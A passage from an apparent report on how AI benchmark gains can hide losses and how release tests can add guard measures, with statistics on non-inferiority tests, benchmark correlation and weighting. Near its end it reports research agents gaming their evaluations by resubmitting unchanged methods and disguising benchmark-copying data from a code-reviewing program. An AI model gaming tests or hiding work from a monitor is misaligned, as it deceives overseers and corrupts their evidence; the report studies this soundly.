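Testing pupils before and after the lessons might not have revealed the harm either. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) propose judging an AI system by how it changes what its users can do, with the user's prior ability as the baseline for lasting effects. Suppose a pupil with GPT Base scored 20 before the lessons and 25 afterwards. On that measure, the pupil gained 5 points. Only a comparison with pupils who practised without AI would show that the pupil would otherwise have gained 10.

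The trial covered one subject in one school with a chatbot from 2023. Pupils in the same class also share a teacher and influence one another, so the trial provides less evidence than one with 1,000 unconnected pupils would. Nor does it show how much unaided skill matters. Someone who will always have AI at hand may lose little by forgetting a method, but will still need to know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

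FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a more recent working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026), as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning. The paper had not yet passed peer review. GPT Tutor's different design avoided most of the harm, which is a reason not to treat this as a general effect of AI.

### Skills at work

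Adults who learn on the job face a similar choice between finishing a task and understanding it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, people learned an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Those who had an AI assistant understood it less well afterwards than those who didn't. The trial shows that people may fail to gain a new skill, but not that they lose skills they already have.

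A 2025 study examined deskilling, or the loss of an existing skill, among endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. Software can mark suspicious areas on their screens as they work. The study compared unassisted examinations from before and after the clinics introduced this software. The doctors found growths less often in the later period.

Deskilling would explain this, but so might a change in the patients. Suppose doctors find growths in 30% of older patients and 20% of younger ones. If the share of older patients among those examined without AI falls from 80% to 40%, the overall detection rate drops from 28% to 24%, even though the doctors are as skilled as before. This could happen if doctors began to reserve the software for higher-risk patients. Staffing and workload can also change between two periods.

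A difference-in-differences comparison with clinics that had not introduced the software would be stronger, and randomly assigning doctors to periods with and without AI would be stronger still. Until such studies are done, this one is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance but only weak evidence of how much skill they lose. Even a proven loss would have to be weighed against the growths that doctors find with the software and would otherwise miss.

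### When the average rises and a group loses

A score that averages over all users gives the most weight to the largest group. For example, a support chatbot might solve 80% of problems both for most customers and for the tenth who write in a less common language. If a new version solves 90% for the majority but only 60% for that tenth, the average rises to 87%, although the smaller group is much worse off.

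If the old version had also solved only 60% of the smaller group's problems, the new average would still be 87%, but the harm would predate the new version. To tell the two cases apart, a company needs enough separate results for each group under both versions. With 50 test questions per group and success rates near 60%, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 10 points, so even a sizeable loss could look like chance.

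Many benchmarks contain little material about smaller groups. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places. They also cite an experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues (2025), in which averaging hid a model's weakness in subjects that made up little of the test. Branford and Kraft expect the same to happen with demographic groups. The arithmetic supports this, since a small group's results have little effect on an average, but it does not show how large the hidden differences are in any particular model.

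### Lower toxicity scores and worse service

Developers often measure how abusive a language model's output is with a toxicity score, which a separate program assigns to each piece of text. Work in 2021 found that lowering a model's toxicity score could also make the model worse at handling text by and about minority groups, an early example of harm being shifted between groups.

This can happen because the scoring program makes more mistakes on some kinds of text. The name of a minority group often appears in insults, so the program may learn to flag sentences because they contain the name. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless sentences overall but 20% of those that mention a particular group, removing flagged sentences from the training data removes four times as large a share of harmless text about that group. The model then produces less abuse, but it also has fewer examples of how people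 normally write about the group and how its members write.

The toxicity score was a flawed proxy before anyone used it in training, but the language model got worse only when developers changed it to improve the score. Branford and Kraft note that RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark, still relies on an automatic scorer called Perspective despite research on the scorer's biases, and that larger sets of tests for responsible AI include the benchmark. Perspective's operator is due to shut it down, which gives developers a chance to check a replacement for the same flaws.

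### Health spending as a stand-in for need

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues described an American algorithm that helped choose patients for extra medical care. It used health care spending as a proxy for how much care people needed. But spending also depends on whether patients can get to a doctor and what the doctor orders, and it was lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients. Too few Black patients therefore qualified for the extra care.

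Two equally ill patients might cost different amounts next year, one $10,000 and the other $6,000 because of poorer access to treatment. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only the first gets extra help, even if the spending forecast is perfect. A developer therefore could not solve the problem by making the forecast more accurate.

This was a poor proxy from the start, and the evidence doesn't show that it shifted a cost. Showing a shift would require comparing the algorithm with an earlier version, or with how doctors previously chose patients, and finding that Black patients had become less likely to get help. The remedy is also different. Developers who find that a detoxified model handles some groups' text badly can adjust the training or restore the older model, whereas the health programme needed a better measure of illness.

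### Unequal errors in newer models

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 documented cases in which AI systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. They classify six as failures that an average concealed, including racial and gender bias in GPT-4, a tenant-screening score that obscured differences by race, and the health-spending algorithm. Because they chose cases where something had gone wrong, the list does not show how common such failures are. Most cases also concern a single system, and a disparity in one system does not show that a higher score caused it.

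Han's experiment with a 2026 model is better evidence of a cause because it had a control group. The models trained to give shorter answers also gave more stereotyped answers than the control models. A company that judged this training only by answer length would have counted it as a complete success.

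## Evidence that benchmark gains carry over

Improvements on a benchmark often carry over to new questions of the same kind, and models that do better on one test tend to do better on others. Both findings suggest that at least some gains are real. There is less evidence that higher scores lead to more or better finished work, and some of the evidence is against it.

### New test images, nearly the same ranking

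By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image-recognition systems on the same two sets of labelled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The systems might have become good at those test pictures and little else. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran a decade's worth of models on both the old and new sets.

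Accuracy on the new test sets fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10, but the order of the models barely changed. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The later models' lead therefore grew on the new pictures, whereas it would have shrunk if they had mainly adapted to the old ones.

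The pictures in the new ImageNet test were probably just harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the test, all correctly labelled, which differed in how many workers had picked each picture as an example of its category. On the version with the highest agreement among workers, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test, while on the version whose agreement was closest to the original's, it was 11.8 points lower.

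A simple model shows how a ranking can survive such a drop. Suppose every picture has a difficulty and every system a skill. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a system with skill s has

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Let all pictures be equally hard, so that σ is 0, and compare systems with skills of 1 and 1.5. At a difficulty of 0 they score 84% and 93%. At a difficulty of 0.5 they score 69% and 84%. Both scores fall, but the better system stays ahead because the change affects difficulty and not skill. Its lead also grows from 9 points to 15, since it no longer has a score close to the maximum. Recht and colleagues present this as one way the pattern could arise, not as its proven cause.

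The ranking can change when systems differ in more than skill. If two systems are equally skilled but one has memorised some of the old test's answers, it will lead on the old test and tie on the new one. Koyejo also warns that some families of models are trained more heavily for a particular kind of task, which distorts the ranking even without cheating. The ranking is least reliable among systems with similar scores. The top system on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one and the fourth came first, though both scored 72.2% on the new test.

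### One factor behind many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index extends the idea of a single skill to language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Epoch AI can then use a model's index value to estimate its score on each benchmark. This depends on benchmarks ranking models in similar orders, which they mostly do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

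Researchers often summarise this agreement with principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If every pair of K tests has correlation r, the first component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average rank correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks, for which the formula gives 81%. The measured first component accounted for 79%.

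Other studies also find one dominant factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyses a small set of well-known models and cites an earlier, much larger study by Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses scores from a public leaderboard.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
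| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 (including different settings of one model) | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared, while factor analysis, which some of these researchers used, sets aside errors specific to one test. The percentages also depend on the choice of benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI reports that the first component accounted for only about half of the variance in the more varied data behind its index.

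For human intelligence tests, Krakauer puts the first factor's typical share of the variance at 40–60%. But developers build each AI model to beat its predecessors, so models are not a natural population, and their benchmark scores may correlate partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the first factor's share of the variance common to several benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the true fall could be zero or more than 30 percentage points. Krakauer found a share of 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% among later ones. The second figure comes from only four models, so it can't establish that abilities are becoming less correlated.

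### What correlation says about tasks nobody tested

Two explanations of the general factor have different consequences for unmeasured tasks. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve that ability improve performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a task that nobody tests or trains for would improve in the deep world and could stagnate in the contingent one.

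Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the next component separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's, though its statistical significance was borderline. Relative to their general level, the Claude models were good at carrying out tasks with a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which roughly matches what Anthropic was known to prioritise.

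A model's scores on some tests can predict its results on tests it has not taken. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected answers from 65 models on 163 tasks. They gave a new model only 16 questions, choosing each based on its previous answers, and predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. The method uses other models' answers to estimate how hard each task's questions are, so it can't predict performance on a task that no model has attempted. The main analysis also excluded reasoning models.

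Zhu tested how well a model's scores on other benchmarks predicted its score on each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work or the use of software tools. The model's average score on the other 11 benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in its score on the one left out. The relation is strong, but those 11 included the other three work-like benchmarks, and all 12 came from one leaderboard.

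A strong overall correlation can also hide an exception. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.92 between 17 models' teamwork scores and a public index of their general capability. However, the more capable models tended to do worse at handling conflict, with a correlation of −0.34. With 17 models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, but a buyer who relied on the overall correlation would have no reason to check how well a model handles conflict.

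A comparison between models also cannot rule out a loss within each one. Suppose post-training raises a model's mathematics score from 50 to 60 and lowers its score for declining unanswerable questions from 50 to 45. Two years later, similar training takes a better base model from 70 to 80 in mathematics and from 70 to 65 in declining. Between the two finished models, mathematics rises from 60 to 80 and declining from 45 to 65. Both scores rise even though each round of training lowered the declining score, because the improvement in the base model was larger than the loss. Only testing the same model before and after training, as in the tests that exposed the losses in routing and abstention, would reveal this.

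Tests with a common format can also share a flaw. If most of them give no credit for "I don't know", models that guess will score higher across the tests, and their guessing will look like part of a general ability. Adding more tests of the same kind would strengthen the correlation between scores without exposing the problem, but a different kind of test may expose it. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor across a leaderboard's tests. After accounting for this factor, it also found a negative relationship between results on a common-sense test and a test of factual accuracy.

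### From scores to finished work

The best experimental evidence that better models help people work comes from two trials by the economist Merali. In one, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali gave each of 300 professional translators one of 13 models or none. Each tenfold increase in a model's training computation made the translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations.

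In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. The estimated effect of a tenfold increase in training computation alone was about 6%, roughly half the earlier estimate, and was not statistically significant. Merali relates working time to release dates and computation, not to benchmark scores, so the trial supports the relation between scores and work only indirectly. The 8% may also overstate the advantage of a newer model over an older one, because the analysis treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. Part of the estimated gain may therefore come from having any AI at all.

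Gains in quality, however, did not carry over to users. On analysis and writing tasks, the models' unaided work improved by about half a point on a scale of 0 to 7 for each tenfold increase in computation, and the best models scored above 6. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved the drafts of weak models and worsened those of strong ones. A test of the models alone would therefore have overstated the gain. This is not a cost shift, because people with the newer models did no worse than people with the older ones.

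*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares benchmark scores with results at work more directly. Claude Fable 5 scored about 11 points higher than the alternative on SWE-Bench Pro, but the same developers' pull requests were no more likely to be merged when they had it than during a 19-day suspension, when they had to do without it. The researchers found the same in five other upgrades, where developers chose their models.

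Their explanation is that the older models could already do most of what developers asked. If both models can handle 90% of requests, and the newer one's success rate on the rest is 11 points higher, its overall success rate is only about one point higher. Developers may also have given the better model harder work, which would hide an improvement. The merge rate also does not measure time saved, which the researchers say would require a randomised trial. The result is a reason not to expect 11% more accepted code, though the upgrade may still have been useful. Neither this result nor the flat revert rate at the company that doubled its merged pull requests gives any sign of hidden damage.

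*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports experiments with 3,750 participants. In a task with a clear goal, about half of the gain from upgrading the model came from people changing their instructions to suit the new model. A benchmark that gives both models the same instructions would not measure that half, so a score can understate a gain as well as overstate it.

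*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people made forecasts with AI. People who were more curious, more intellectually humble and better at seeing other perspectives tended to forecast better with AI, while raw cognitive ability predicted only how well people did alone. One group of AI users, whom the researchers call validators, did worse than people who worked without AI. These findings are preliminary, and the researchers are preparing a larger study.

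### Guiding research and certifying a product

Koyejo's distinction between a compass and a certificate reconciles these results. It follows one that the philosopher Michael Scriven drew for programme evaluation in 1967, between formative evaluation, which helps people improve a programme while they develop it, and summative evaluation, which judges the finished programme. The ImageNet ranking was good enough for formative evaluation even though the accuracy figures did not hold on new pictures. On this view, critics who say that benchmarks are broken are objecting to their use as certificates, not to the use as compasses that researchers defend.

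Critics can reply that buyers and regulators do use the scores as certificates. Koyejo accepts this and blames the practice of moving a score from one use to another without new evidence. That argument is right about what a score can prove, but it is a weaker defence of public leaderboards. Once a score decides sales, companies have a reason to aim at it, as they did by testing many private versions on Chatbot Arena, and the score also becomes a less reliable guide to progress.

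The evidence that rankings hold comes mostly from comparing many models of widely different ability. But a developer often compares two versions of one model whose scores differ by a point or two. Their order is then least certain, and a loss in some other behaviour can go unnoticed.

A benchmark can also be a reliable guide to an ability few people need. Reiter, in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, objects that hardly anyone uses language models to solve the mathematical problems in popular tests. He works on AI for patients, where models often write text that upsets people, and found little support for building a test of emotional appropriateness. Without such a test, he argues, developers treat the ability as less important, which further reduces interest in testing it. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that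 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to subjects such as mathematics and coding, while related occupations make up 3.5% of American jobs. Reiter acknowledges that programmers use AI far more than most workers do, so the comparison exaggerates the mismatch.

Wan and colleagues built cheaper tests from the tasks of particular occupations. Across ten models, these tests predicted results on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, better than general benchmarks did. A score is more useful to a buyer when the test is close to the intended job and, as Zhu advises, the models compared were released at about the same time. Even then, an 11-point lead is a good reason to include a model in a trial, but it doesn't predict how much more work the model will finish.

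## Adding measures to tests before release

Before release, a laboratory can look for shifted burdens by testing the old and new versions of a system on more than the ability it set out to improve. The additional tests serve as guard measures, which nobody is trying to improve but which must not get worse by more than a stated margin. For the shop's support chatbot, the target would be the number of closed tickets, and the guards might be the number of calls to warehouse staff and the accuracy of refund advice.

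### Setting a margin

Technology companies already use guards when they test product changes. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rules. In an experiment meant to increase music listening, Spotify may guard podcast listening, so that it notices if people play more music only because they have given up podcasts.

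For a language model, the procedure could run as follows:

1. State the target and the gain that would justify a release.
2. Choose the behaviours that must not worsen and decide how to measure each one.
3. Set a margin for each, meaning the largest acceptable loss, before seeing any results.
4. Give both versions the same questions and calculate the change with its 95% confidence interval.
5. Pass the guard only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

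The last step is a non-inferiority test, a method from drug trials. Guidance from the European Medicines Agency recommends the same order, with the margin fixed in the trial protocol.

Suppose the shop will accept a drop of up to 2 percentage points in the accuracy of refund advice. Both versions answer the same 1,000 questions. The new version gets 55 wrong that the old one got right, and 45 right that the old one got wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 1 point lower, and the 95% interval for the change runs from about −3 to +1.

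This loss is not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a loss of 3 points, which is more than the shop allows. The test shows neither that the new version is safe on this measure nor that it is harmful, and the shop needs more questions to find out. With 4,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between −1.98 and −0.02. The loss would then be statistically significant, but the guard would pass. A consultancy report on medical trials (YHEC, 2021) describes such a result as statistically inferior but not clinically significant.

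| Estimated change | 95% interval | Statistically significant loss? | Passes with a 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 to +1 | No | No, a larger loss is still possible |
| −1 | −1.98 to −0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | −9 to +9 | No | No, the test is too small |
| −4 | −5 to −3 | Yes | No, the loss is too large |

The third row is roughly what a test with 50 questions would give. If a laboratory only checks for significant losses, asking fewer questions makes it less likely to find one and so more likely to pass. A non-inferiority test removes that advantage, because fewer questions give a wider interval, which makes it harder to rule out an unacceptable loss.

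For some behaviours, a change in either direction is a problem. A chatbot that refuses more requests may turn away harmless ones, and one that refuses fewer may help with dangerous ones. An equivalence test checks for both changes by requiring the whole confidence interval to lie between −2 and +2.

EMA says that no rule for choosing a margin covers every situation, and it asks for clinical as well as statistical reasons. For a chatbot that answers a million refund questions a year, a 2-point drop means 20,000 more wrong answers, and the shop has to decide whether it could accept that. Small losses can also add up. Five releases that each lose 1.5 points would all pass with a 2-point margin, but together they would lose 7.5 points, so a laboratory should also compare each release with a fixed older version.

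### Comparing versions question by question

The intervals above depend on comparing the two versions' answers to each question. If the shop had analyzed the scores as though each version had answered different questions, the interval for 1,000 questions would have been about −5.4 to +3.4 at an accuracy near 50%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) that this mistake hides real losses.

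Their method adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It leaves out questions on which the versions agree. If the new version is no worse, each remaining question is equally likely to favour either version. A split of 55 to 45 or worse against the new version would then occur 18% of the time, and one of 65 to 35 or worse less than 0.2% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1 8B after running part of its calculation at lower numerical precision, which saves money. Accuracy fell by 0.79% across several benchmarks, and a result this lopsided had about a 1 in 59,000 chance of occurring without a real loss. They report that the method can detect drops as small as 0.3%. They also found that rounding errors flip answers between right and wrong even when a change should make no difference. An excess of flips from right to wrong is therefore better evidence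 of damage than the total number of flips.

A developer should read the answers that became wrong even when the total score improved, in case most of them concern one product or one group of customers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied such "negative flips" in multiple-choice questions, mathematics and coding, and found no universal signal that predicts them. A developer therefore has to run both versions to identify them.

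### Choosing what to guard

With a broad, fixed set of tests, each laboratory doesn't have to guess what might go wrong. HELM, an early set released by Stanford researchers in 2022, tested language models in 42 scenarios and reported qualities such as fairness, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a more recent set for agents, records both accuracy and cost.

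Such breadth is still unusual. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined more than 1,300 papers to see whether their benchmarks would help a public body choose an agent. They looked for realistic, connected tasks from public administration, with measures of cost and fairness as well as success, but no benchmark met all their criteria. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness, while 77.6% reported neither and just one reported both. Most of the papers that measured fairness focused almost entirely on it, so a developer who ran only the usual benchmarks would rarely see fairness results.

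The researchers labelled 54 papers by hand, then used a language model for most of the classification. The model's labels matched theirs well for both measures, but the researchers often disagreed with each other about what counted as measuring fairness. The 1.9% figure for fairness is therefore less certain than the figure for cost, though any plausible correction would leave it small. "Cost" here means the expense of running the agent, so even the benchmarks that report it may omit the time colleagues spend checking the agent's work.

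Users' complaints can suggest more specific measures. OpenAI promised sycophancy tests only after people had noticed the flattery in GPT-4o. A laboratory could turn each confirmed complaint into several test conversations and run them on every later version. But people complain only about harm they notice. Pupils who overestimate what they have learned will not report the problem, and people harmed by a system they never use may have nowhere to report it. Tests built from complaints therefore can't replace user trials.

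Developers can also choose what to measure by considering which behaviours the target might compete with. A developer who wants shorter answers has a clear reason to check that the model still gives risk warnings. One who rewards verifiable answers should check whether the model still declines unanswerable questions. A cross-effect matrix from steering experiments, which shows how steering one behaviour changes others, can suggest less obvious behaviours to test.

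Developers should keep some tests hidden, since a model can score better on a published measure without improving the behaviour it is meant to track. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a review of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven had no held-out tasks. Of the other ten, only five held out tasks different enough to show whether an agent's ability was as general as its developers claimed.

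Another option is to replace some of the test questions before each release. Both the old and new versions of the system must then answer the new questions. Otherwise, harder questions could make the new version look worse when it isn't, and easier ones could hide a real decline.

### Guards that allowed large losses

The choice of guards and the rule for passing them both mattered in a recent experiment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to raise a model's score on three to five safety benchmarks. In each attempt, they proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the result to plan the next attempt.

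The best methods reduced all ten problems. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and, for the most part, to simulated conversations with an AI auditor. These results are good evidence that the gains did not come only from optimizing for the original test.

Three guard tests limited which methods the agents could submit: 300 questions from MMLU, which tests college-level knowledge; 200 math word problems from GSM8K; and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions. The evaluator rejected a method if the trained model's 95% interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

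With the chosen methods, the model's knowledge score stayed level or rose in eight of the ten cases, and its mathematics score did so in seven. Its instruction-following score fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, including those for deception and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The methods in those five cases still passed, because the intervals would have separated only if the score had dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged."

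A more sensitive rule would have detected smaller drops with the same questions. If a model scores 70% on 200 prompts, its score must fall by about 13 points before the confidence intervals for the two scores stop overlapping. Testing the difference directly would flag a fall of about 9 points, even if the two scores were independent, and comparing results question by question could detect smaller falls. Under all of these rules, a method still passes unless there is evidence of harm. A non-inferiority test requires evidence that any fall is smaller than a set margin. With a margin of, say, 3 points, a method that lowered the score by 10 would have failed.

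Because Chen and colleagues tested each model before and after the same training, the result is good evidence that the training that improved safety also made the models worse at following instructions. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck, although the experiments used only five original models, so some comparisons share a starting score. The researchers also warn that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure. The guard measures would not have detected worse writing, weaker coding or less help for speakers of other languages.

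A second experiment used more relevant checks. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, targeting all ten problems at once. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten, made the model suspect more often that it was being tested, or made it refuse harmless requests more often. The best of more than 50 solutions reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

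### Turning several measures into a decision

A laboratory with a target and several guards still has to choose a version. Suppose it has three candidates to replace its current model, and enough data to ignore measurement error:

| Version | Right answers | Unanswerable questions declined | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 70% | $1.00 |
| A | 90% | 66% | $2.00 |
| B | 84% | 71% | $2.50 |
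| C | 83% | 70% | $3.00 |

Reporting the three columns separately shows all the results but leaves readers to decide how to weigh them. This suits a public benchmark because its readers have different needs. A hospital may care most about declined questions, while a student may care most about price.

A trade-off curve leaves out options that nobody should want. Version C is excluded because it is worse than B on every measure. The other three stay on the curve because each is best on at least one measure, and the curve doesn't show which of them to choose.

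With minimum thresholds, a version has to meet every limit before its target score counts. If the share of declined questions may fall by at most 2 points, version A fails despite its 90% accuracy, and B is the most accurate version left. Thresholds protect behaviour that should not be traded for any gain elsewhere, but they can be abrupt, since a version that loses 2.1 points is rejected while one that loses 1.9 points is not penalised at all.

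In a weighted sum, a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. If a point of accuracy and a point of declined questions count equally and each dollar subtracts 2 points, version A scores 152 and version B scores 150. If declined questions count double, B leads by 221 to 218. The result therefore depends on a judgement about weights that readers of the score may not see. According to Schultzberg and colleagues, companies need prolonged research and broad internal agreement to design such a score, and experimenters may find a complicated one hard to interpret. Spotify instead uses separate tests with a stated decision rule.

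The automated researchers' score was a compromise between the two approaches. It was the geometric mean of the improvements on the safety benchmarks, each expressed as a share of the possible improvement. A method that achieved 90% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 10% on another would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. A method that failed to improve one of the benchmarks scored zero. This discourages neglect of any behaviour the benchmarks measure, but not of behaviours they leave out.

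### Weighting each question by its value

Most benchmarks report an ordinary average, which is implicitly a weighted sum that values every question equally. Haupt and colleagues calculate what the weights should be if a laboratory will try to raise whatever score the benchmark's author publishes.

In the simplest version of the model, the benchmark has one item, whose value to society is w. The item's improvability, x, is high when performance can be raised with little effort. Its variance, s, measures how much the result varies by chance, for instance between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The laboratory's aversion to risk is r.

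If the author gives the item a weight v, the laboratory puts in effort until more would cost more than it earns, and performance rises by xv. Society gains wxv. Against this stand the cost of the effort, xv²/2, and the burden of risk, rsv²/2. The difference is greatest when

v = xw / (x + rs)

The table applies this to three items that are equally valuable to society:

| Item | w | x | rs | Best weight v |
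|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to improve, steady results | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Expensive to improve, steady results | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expensive to improve, erratic results | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

With many items, matrices replace x and s, because the same training may improve several items together. The principle is the same, and if luck had no effect, the best weights would equal the social values.

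The third item is as important as the others but gets a quarter of the first item's weight, because a heavy weight would do more to expose the laboratory to chance than to encourage useful work. A minimum threshold may therefore protect an important behaviour with erratic results better than including it in the weighted sum would. A threshold doesn't fully solve the problem, because asking more questions reduces random variation in the test results but not between training runs.

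Haupt and colleagues estimated the three quantities for questions in OLMES, a collection of common benchmarks. To estimate social value, they used a survey in which 1,500 workers said which of their tasks they would like AI to take over and where they wanted to stay involved. They then used a language model to identify the kinds of work each question resembled. On this measure, at least one general-knowledge question ranked above all 52 mathematical questions in the comparison, both for work that people wanted to hand over and for work in which they wanted help.

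Haupt and colleagues also found that training on example answers was the cheapest way to improve half of the questions, while larger-scale initial training was cheapest for only 14%. Equal weights may therefore lead laboratories to focus on whatever a little extra training can fix. They estimated improvability using models with 4 billion parameters and variance using models with 410 million, all far smaller than leading systems, and did not combine the estimates into a final set of weights.

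Improvability and variance can be measured, but somebody has to choose the social values. Haupt and colleagues call their choice "pro-worker" and say it omits consumers, firms, students, scientific users and effects on safety. A survey of patients or teachers could produce a different ranking of the same questions. A company can reasonably set the weights for a tool that only its own staff use. For a public benchmark that affects what many laboratories build, the author should at least publish the weights, say whose preferences they represent, and show how the ranking changes under different weights.

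### Expense, false alarms and new targets

Every measure added to a test costs money. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the total cost of testing HELM's first 30 models at roughly $100,000. Running nine models once on each of nine benchmarks cost the Holistic Agent Leaderboard about $40,000, and eight runs would cost about $320,000. Outside researchers may be unable to afford this, which would leave the most reliable tests to the companies that build the models.

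The same article cites work by Perlitz and colleagues that produced nearly the same ranking on HELM with 100 to 200 times less computation. For agent benchmarks, the reduction was only 2 to 3.5 times. But a small test that ranks very different models correctly may have far too few questions to rule out a 2-point loss between two versions of one model. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions on which the versions are unlikely to differ. This let them cut one benchmark, MMLU Pro, by almost half while keeping most of the questions on which the versions differed.

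More guards also mean more mistaken results. If a laboratory checks 20 unchanged behaviours for a significant loss at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. But Schultzberg and colleagues show that non-inferiority tests need no stricter significance level when a version must pass all of them, because a version that has truly lost the full margin on one guard can pass that guard's test only by chance, however many others it passes.

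The more likely mistake is then to block a harmless version. If each of 20 guards has an 80% chance of passing a version that changed nothing, all 20 will pass it only about 1% of the time. Under the correction that Schultzberg and colleagues recommend, each guard would need a 99% chance of passing it to keep the overall chance at 80%. That takes about 2.3 times as many questions per guard, which adds to the expense.

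A laboratory can tolerate some errors when it uses many comparisons only to decide where to look. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether training small models to judge their own abilities had changed what they could solve. It made 4,848 comparisons, one for each pairing of a question with a trained model. Testing each at the 5% level could have flagged up to about 240 by chance. The researchers instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged results that are wrong, and flagged 32 comparisons, all in coding. They caution that the remaining comparisons do not prove that performance stayed the same, since 32 attempts per question can miss small changes.

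Finally, a developer who tries many methods can find one that passes a guard by luck, just as private testing on Chatbot Arena let companies pick a lucky score. If 150 methods all lose exactly the permitted margin, and each has an independent 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 98%. A laboratory can reduce this risk by testing its final choice once more, on questions it didn't use in the search.

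Chen and colleagues also found that the automated researchers tried to game their tests in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to hide this from the program that reviewed its code. One agent planned to describe its new training examples as generic so that they would not look like copies of IFEval, one of the three guards. None of the disguised attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

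## Measuring consequences in use

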